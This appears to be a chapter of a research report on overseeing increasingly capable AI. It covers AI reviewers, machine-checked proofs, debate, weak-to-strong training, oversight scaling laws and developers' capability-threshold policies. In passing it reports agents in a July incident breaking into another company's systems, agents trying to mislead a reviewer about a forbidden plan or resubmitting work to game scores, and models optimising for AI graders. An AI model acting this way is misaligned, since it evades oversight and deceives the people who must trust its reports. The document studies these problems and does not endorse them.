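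Outsiders can check only some of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a combined six days at OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which concerned the agents' behaviour. Most of what is known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

### The case that control can keep pace

OpenAI says that "humans are still central to AI development", according to TechRadar, and people there do still choose the research priorities. This matters because it prevents agents from starting whole projects that nobody wants, but it does not ensure that agents pursue the chosen aims acceptably. For example, people had also chosen the tests that the agents were taking in July.

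Having AI review AI addresses the shortage of human time more directly. When OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records from the July incident, the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions. AI reviewers don't get tired, and a company can add more of them as output grows. If a human and an AI reviewer each miss 20% of faults, together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. The same is true of two AI reviewers, and models with similar training are especially likely to share weaknesses.

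AI review may also leave people with much of the work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed. Those written by bots were 21.5% less likely to be merged at any given time, and took longer to evaluate. This could mean that projects rightly rejected poor work, but it does not suggest that an AI review is enough to decide whether to merge.

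A model may also learn to produce whatever its reviewer will rate highly. The newsletter TheZvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at doing this for AI graders, though the result may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, but if it is right, AI review would be least reliable where people depend on it most, in work they don't check themselves. Whether better methods can prevent this depends on how well people can check work they could not do.

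Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that control does not depend on people reading everything. Engineers already limit the damage from complex systems by giving each part only the access it needs, making actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. They would combine such measures with audits, monitoring and simpler, more reliable AI systems that watch more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They want regulation to fill the gaps.

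Their main example is self-driving cars. They describe Waymo as cautious and open about safety, and it leads the industry. Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed commercially. But a car crash happens in public, and regulators can revoke a licence after it. Customers and regulators may not see a flaw in research inside an AI company until it has spread into several models, and market forces can't punish the failure until someone outside the company sees it.

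After the July incident, OpenAI delayed its frontier research at significant cost, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, according to Axios. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies and governments learn from accidents. But the response came after agents had broken into another company's systems, and learning from accidents works only as long as people can recover from them.

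Their optimism also rests on a prediction that AI will not be much more capable than people who work with AI. For example, they expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, notes that their account of how people and AI would divide work leaves out superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually understood. If AI does become much more capable than people who work with it, simple systems and human auditors will be less able to judge the work of the most capable models, and oversight will depend more on limits that don't require such judgement, such as restricted access.

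*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out where Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, despite their different conclusions. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until a much stronger and more general form of it exists, and to keep failing at some routine tasks even after it has saturated today's benchmarks. They disagree mostly about what happens after that.

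Several measurements could favour one side before then. A company could plant faults in agents' work every month and publish what share its human and AI reviewers together caught. If that share held steady while output doubled, it would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but if it fell, it would support the fifth premise. Another useful measurement is the time between the first sign of a serious problem and the decision to stop. It was almost eight weeks in 2026, so a few hours in the next such case would be a great improvement.

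It is not yet clear whether AI models' reasoning will keep getting harder to read. If it becomes easier to monitor without a loss of ability, developers can probably build models that are both capable and legible. If each new model is more capable and harder to read than the last, people will have to rely on its actions and results alone. Auditors could check whether human competence is keeping up by asking researchers to explain their agents' work unaided.

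Authority to halt AI work is the hardest condition to observe, because a company that never stops its agents may have had no reason to. The most informative evidence would be how a company responds when an engineer halts an expensive training run over a warning that turns out to be false. If the company treats the decision as correct, other engineers will be more willing to stop the next run.

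## How people can check work they could not do themselves

People can often recognise a right answer they could not have found. Few could say which two whole numbers multiply to 8,051, but most people can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. How well people can oversee AI systems that outperform them depends partly on how much of AI research has answers that are easier to check than to find.

### From proofs to safety claims

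The table lists five kinds of research output, starting with the one that is cheapest to check.

| Output | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | The theorem may not be the one people meant |
| Faster program | Time it and compare its results with the old program's | Wrong results on inputs nobody tried |
| Experimental result | Repeat the experiment | A design flaw that every repetition shares |
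| Research direction | Pursue it for months or years | What the rejected directions would have produced |
| Claim that a model is safe | Test the model and study how it works | Behaviour that appears only outside the tests |

No program can check a research direction before the work is done, so people rely on expert opinion instead. METR did this when its staff scored evaluations that models had designed.

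Safety claims are even harder to check because they cover everything a model will do. As with random audits, if a model misbehaves in a share p of cases, 3/p random tests still have about a 5% chance of all looking clean. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes 3,000 clean tests, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million. If 30,000 agents each took one action a minute, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about every half hour. Even three million clean tests are weak evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

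### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice this takes a computer. In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that a panel of twelve referees reviewed the proof for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check the proof by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

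Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author, human or AI, writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A large, complicated part of the software translates this code into a minimal logical language, and a small part, the kernel, checks each step of the translation against fixed rules. If the author or the translation software makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result. Users therefore don't have to trust the proof's author or understand the proof themselves.

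People who use the proof checker Lean to verify a proof still have to read the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

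This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is more dangerous to write a statement that is true only because it applies to nothing. For example, any claim about every number that is both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it established something.

Some statements are very hard to check for such mistakes. One current attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions behind its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

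Lean code released with a paper does not always check the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with code could easily assume it did. The company has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

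*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that calls to do it as quickly as possible could lead to lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could cause such damage, because theorems that use it would not mean what people think they mean.

Checking also takes equipment. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a well-known list of 100 challenges. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code, but his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard was competent to check the work, but he depended on the company he was checking for the equipment to do it.

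### Who has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than in conventional form. That is far more than any person could check by reading.

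The theorem itself takes one line. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

This wording comes from Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make this proof work.

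The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published a day after the release, is the main document vouching for the proof. It expresses full confidence in the proof because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contains no running code, so a malicious program hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

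Two mathematicians outside Anthropic have published details of their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that every file compiled and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because someone could otherwise get a proof to compile by adding its conclusion as an axiom. Two independently written kernels accepted the whole exported proof. Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated the log, on the evening of 20 November. According to the communities' statement, it had accepted the export by the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran similar checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

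The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked four more theorems, including a version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Checking the proof took much less time than finding it. Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The faster of the two independent kernels checked the proof in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads, but compiling the files first takes many hours.

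Understanding the proof will take far longer. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge admits he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its 22 November draft still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. No mathematician had read this shorter version in full when ITHome reported on it in *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

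A machine check is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but anyone deciding which problem to attack next, or whether the method will work elsewhere, needs to understand the argument, which the check does not explain. A machine check is also not enough to win the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a solution. Its conditions include publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

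### AI critics and debate

Most AI research has no equivalent of the kernel. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisors could not do or check unaided. The simplest method is to have an AI criticise the work. A person who might never find a mistake in a long report can often confirm it once the AI points it out.

A model can help people check work by pointing out possible flaws, an approach OpenAI tested early. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also invented problems, and ruling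 out many of these uses up the time a critic is meant to save reviewers. It invented problems less often when a person worked with it than when it worked alone.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge pick the winner. Suppose a conclusion rests on a chain of 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. One debater says which half contains the error, the other defends that half, and they repeat the process on the disputed half. After about ten rounds, a single step is left, and the judge has to check only that one. If debaters expect to lose when they defend a false step, honesty should be the better strategy.

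In the first experiment in *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving and colleagues, 2018), the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. With debate, human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

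These debaters had information that the judges lacked, which is different from being more intelligent. A quotation from a hidden text can settle a question about a story, but not whether a subtle statistical argument is sound. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that judges did clearly better with debate than unaided when the text was hidden, but that results on other tasks were mixed.

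Debate can also fail in principle. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument so large that the opponent knows it must contain an error but cannot say where. The search for the wrong step then never starts, and the judge sees a confident debater whose opponent cannot name a fault.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

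Another approach accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks how much they matter. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model label examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result with the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

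The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between the two models, provided the training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they contradicted the labels. GPT-4 had presumably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels mostly helped identify the task. But ordinary training rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to how developers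 train models on human judgement.

A student model can overcome its supervisor's random mistakes more easily than systematic ones. If the supervisor mislabels one example in five at random, the correct pattern is still the most common in the data. If the supervisor always rewards confident reports over accurate ones, the student may learn to sound confident. People who rate work they don't understand are likely to make systematic mistakes.

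The PGR formula also requires a ceiling, which can't be calculated for work beyond human ability because there are no correct labels. Developers can therefore measure PGR only on tasks they can already check, and must hope that the result holds for the rest.

### Oversight as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. It treats oversight as a game and uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players. A player rated G points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(G/400)), so a player rated 400 points lower has an expected score of about 9%.

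"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed in four games played by language models. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer looked for a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated conflict in which the stronger model tried to escape control. The rates were lower at larger gaps. The variation between games matters as much as this decline, because an overseer that can manage a stronger model in one setting may usually fail to manage the same model in another.

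These estimates already account for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so more stages are not always better. Suppose the rules favour the overseer by 400 points. With one stage across a gap of 400 points, the two sides are even, so oversight succeeds half the time. Two stages of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four stages of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together.

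The games are artificial, and a real company could stop to investigate after a suspicious move. A model's general rating may also not predict how well it deceives. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any particular laboratory, but the advice is still practical. Developers gain more from changing conditions to favour the overseer, for example by making the stronger system's work easier to inspect, than from adding layers of supervision.

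### AI systems that do alignment research

AI might help people find better methods for supervising and training AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in August. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery of users and reward hacking, and assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train each fault out of a small model. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

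A method's score on each test was the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that it covered, and its overall score was the geometric mean of three to five tests. A method that covered 90% of the distance on two tests and none on a third would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. An agent therefore could not win by doing well on one test and ignoring another. The agent never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked it from accessing a further test. On that hidden test, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

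For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents revised theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, and luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field. A fairer test would give the researchers the same two days, processor and feedback as the agents.

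Another part of the study gives better evidence on whether agents need human direction. Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own. That suggests people's ideas added little here, but people had already chosen the faults and built the tests, which is much of the work of setting a research direction.

The study also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the Opus model's score on an automated audit of behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The weaker and stronger models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a much smaller gap than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Sonnet had also optimised for the same audit, so the score may overstate the quality of its work.

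### Checkers that share the faults of what they check

In the Chen study, the monitors that looked for cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents they watched. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, since a monitor may accept the same tricks as an agent that runs on the same model.

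The checking of the Riemann proof looks even more circular. Claude helped find the proof, and Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code. Claude also wrote one of the proof checkers, con-leche, under heavy supervision, together with a proof that it is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's developers wanted such a checker because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in kernels. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner (2026, *Riemann con leche*) had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

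The circularity is much less worrying here than it seems. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and other checkers that predate con-leche independently accepted the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that these programs work differently from a language model. They apply fixed rules literally, so a persuasive style has no effect on them. Developers wrote them in several programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug. Anyone with a large enough computer can also download the files and repeat the check without Claude.

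An AI reviewer of a research report offers none of these assurances, and adding more reviewers helps only up to a point. Suppose 5% of flawed reports contain a kind of error that no current model can detect, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other flawed reports. One reviewer misses 24% of the flawed reports and three together miss 5.8%, but ten together still miss 5%. A report with ten approvals is therefore only slightly more likely to be sound than one with three, although it looks much safer.

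*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that undetected errors could cause automated safety research to fail even if no AI sabotages it. Much of this research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents and people might both overlook the same systematic mistake. A company would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because the company would know it had failed.

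One option is to give AI systems that do research only problems with tests that people fixed in advance, as in the Chen study. This avoids relying on anyone's impression of a finished report, but it misses faults nobody has written a test for. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new faults from what developers knew about earlier models. People could score its forecasts against faults that later appeared, without judging its reasoning. The model would still learn only from faults that somebody eventually noticed.

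Using models from different developers as reviewers is another partial remedy, since they should share fewer blind spots than two copies of one model. A laboratory could measure the difference by giving several models the same planted faults and counting the ones they all miss.

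## Rules that tie oversight to measured capability

People cannot check everything AI systems produce, and weak models need less checking than strong ones. AI developers therefore have rules that call for stricter safeguards as their models improve. Such a rule has four parts: a measurement of what a model can do, a capability threshold, the safeguards the developer must have in place when a model reaches that threshold, and someone who decides whether the model has reached it.

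A rule that sets a capability threshold is incomplete unless it also specifies how sure a company must be that its AI has reached the threshold. Suppose a company must tighten security once its agents complete half of all week-long research tasks without help, and its test has a margin of error of six percentage points either way. The company would act at a measured rate of 44% if it had to act as soon as the true rate might be 50%, but at 56% if it could wait until it was sure.

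### What three developers measure

The table compares thresholds for AI research in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy as of November 2026.

| Developer | What it measures | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Whether AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
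| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Whether AI is a superhuman research scientist, or brings a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Whether AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team that works on improving AI at similar cost | Better protection against theft, and a safety review before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |
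| Anthropic | Whether AI could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Close monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment tests and public risk reports | Anthropic, with outside review of its reports |

OpenAI's speed threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. If a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's threshold would be reached when a generation took ten weeks, and OpenAI's when it took four and that pace held for several months. OpenAI's text calls for a halt at its threshold, which gives a company a stronger reason to set the threshold high than the closer monitoring Anthropic's text calls for.

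OpenAI may already have passed its "High" level. In the internal survey described earlier, nearly all the researchers preferred the latest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, a comparison close to the one in the framework. But the survey measured preferences, not output, so it is better support for a decision to tighten security than for a claim about how much faster research has become.

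### The case of Anthropic's twofold threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, the pace of AI progress has doubled if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier rate. Zinner explains that the threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the change and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company that doubled its pace by hiring would not qualify.

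The result can depend on the baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has achieved without such help. Suppose its models now gain 20 points a year on an index, it would expect 10 without much help from AI, and its best sustained pace before AI assistance was 12. The pace has doubled relative to the first baseline and risen by two thirds relative to the second.

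Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covered February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low and said it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident of this than before.

Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report than in the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

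A factor of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's later estimate from benchmark scores had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was about as uncertain, there was a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2, compared with 50% for an estimate of exactly 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower this chance somewhat. A more cautious rule, requiring the company to act once there was a 10% chance that it had crossed the threshold, would have applied at an estimate of about 1.6.

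METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) endorses the low-risk rating for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. The threshold is meant as an early warning, so models could cross it while the risk is still low. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

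According to KSL, METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The report accurately described the central estimate but left out how close the judgment was. Readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic should already have its safeguards in place needed that information more than the estimate.

METR had objected before to how Anthropic argues for low risk. In May, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Outside review can therefore improve a company's reasoning, but in both cases the correction came months after the models were in use.

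Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions for Anthropic, is also its responsible scaling officer, so he helps run the policy that the withheld evidence relates to. Anthropic gave its clearest answer to METR's findings on 10 November in a document for investors.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR stated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic: acceleration is below a factor of 2 | Brinsa |
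| 26 October | Anthropic: it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards | Zinner |
| 2 November | Anthropic: it had in the past failed to notice one in time, and might "imminently" meet the threshold | Zinner |
| 5 November | METR: Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July | METR |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain | Zinner |
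| 10 November | Anthropic: it has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and expected future models | Zinner |

The last two statements can both be true because Anthropic assessed one model on 9 November and the direction of its research on 10 November. Its policy allows it to count expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This is sensible for an early warning, but outsiders cannot check the decision because Anthropic has not specified which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

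### What changed after Anthropic met the threshold

For this stage, Anthropic plans a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical work on AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to make its models harder to steal. Rodriguez stresses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic means to have such measures already in place when it reaches the threshold. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

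Some monitoring already existed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that a system checks each action on the company's main agent platform before the agent can carry it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. This shows that the system intervenes, but, as with the flags on GPT-6 Astra, the count doesn't measure how much it missed.

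Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, but the threshold may not have been the cause. Tech Trenches points out that on 26 October, two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. It may have delayed in anticipation of meeting the threshold. Its policy did not require a delay. Anthropic also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

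### Four ways the approach can fail

Tests tend to saturate when a company needs them most. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, so the company was less sure that it was below the threshold. A good test of individual tasks can give a warning before a new model has sped anything up. Without one, the company has to wait until the overall trend changes.

A change in the pace of progress takes time to detect. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year, the pace suddenly doubles, and each model's score has a typical error of two points. After two months, the models are less than two points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. After six months, they are five points above it, but by then the faster research has produced several new models. The company would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after working for half a year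 under its earlier safeguards.

The developer also holds nearly all the data. METR got more access to Anthropic than it expected, but Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR worked from records and interviews, without trying the unreleased models. An evaluator who relies on records can more easily find mistakes in the company's analysis than things the company never measured.

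A required safeguard may also fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. Because reading the company's rules would not have revealed the gap, a threshold system needs regular tests of its safeguards as well as its models.

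Finally, a company can rewrite its own rules. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold, or if Anthropic had added the stronger safeguards and tested the model again to confirm that they were enough. This came with a commitment to pause development if the company could not keep risk acceptable, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

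Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive argued it made no sense to bind the company while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause by the most careful developer could indeed leave less careful ones in front, but every leading company can make this argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Without the commitment, crossing the threshold also has fewer consequences for Anthropic, so the company has less reason to argue that it has not crossed it. That may make its assessments more honest, but it also means they have less effect on what the company does.

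Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its rules and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust and asks whether the company benefited from people relying on promises it later abandoned. Both can be right, because a company can follow the letter of its policy and still leave employees, customers and lawmakers with less protection than they thought they had.

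The newsletter writer Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's threshold definitions had become longer and more specific by August. Greater detail can make a rule harder to evade, but even a change in wording while the company is close to a threshold makes it difficult to tell whether the AI or the rule has changed. Anthropic could remove this doubt by judging the same evidence under both wordings and publishing both results.

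### Evaluators, auditors and safety cases

One remedy for the developer's control of the evidence is to place outside evaluators inside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that leading laboratories host evaluators and give them access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea. McCandlish said this arrangement is separate from METR's 11-week assessment, which he cited as an example of why outside evaluators are useful.

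An evaluator who is there all year could see problems that a visitor would miss. For instance, a permanent evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal alerts could have asked about the warning signs in June, before the July incident, but only if they noticed the right alert among many and understood it.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones says the current arrangement falls far short of that standard of independence. Governments give bank examiners legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic's offices because the company allows it. After one of its staff discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment, METR tightened its rules so that anyone who does this must withdraw from the work. In *AI #195*, Zvi calls OpenAI's own evaluators "somewhat embedded".

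An outside evaluator estimates how capable or dangerous a model is, while an outside auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. In the Anthropic case, an auditor could have compared the public and private versions of the August report and required the company to publish the sentence about plausibly exceeding two. The auditor would have needed little expertise in AI, but would have needed the power to insist on a correction.

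A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to provide them. OpenAI has proposed making safety cases before training continues, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already calls for them before large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds.

When the evidence is unclear, a threshold rule lets a company continue until someone shows that it has crossed the threshold. If training requires a safety case, the company must stop until it can show that continuing is safe. In July 2026, when Anthropic's factor was around 2, a threshold rule allowed the work to continue. A safety case requirement would have meant that Anthropic had to argue that its safeguards were good enough for a factor of 2 or more. It might have succeeded, since METR agreed that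 the risk was low.

The weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them. A team that wants to continue training will look harder for evidence of safety than for evidence against it, and the reviewers may lack the time or data to find what is missing. The remedy is to pay a second team, with the same access as the first, to argue the opposite case. This applies a version of the debate method for AI systems to people.

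### Publishing the pace of research

Companies could also publish measurements that outsiders can track. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Business Today reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development by August, but had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic also published the share of its research computing that went to safety, about 6% in one week of July.

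Anthropic wants other laboratories to release similar figures. The figures would be hard to compare because there is no common method, and each company might rate its own work differently. A single company's figures can still be useful if it keeps its method the same. For example, if the share of work that AI leads doubled while the safety share stayed at 6%, outsiders could ask why the safety share had not grown.

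OpenAI has suggested a measure that leaves less to judgement. According to Zvi, it published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining has improved over time, asked other companies to do the same and proposed the figure as a way to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

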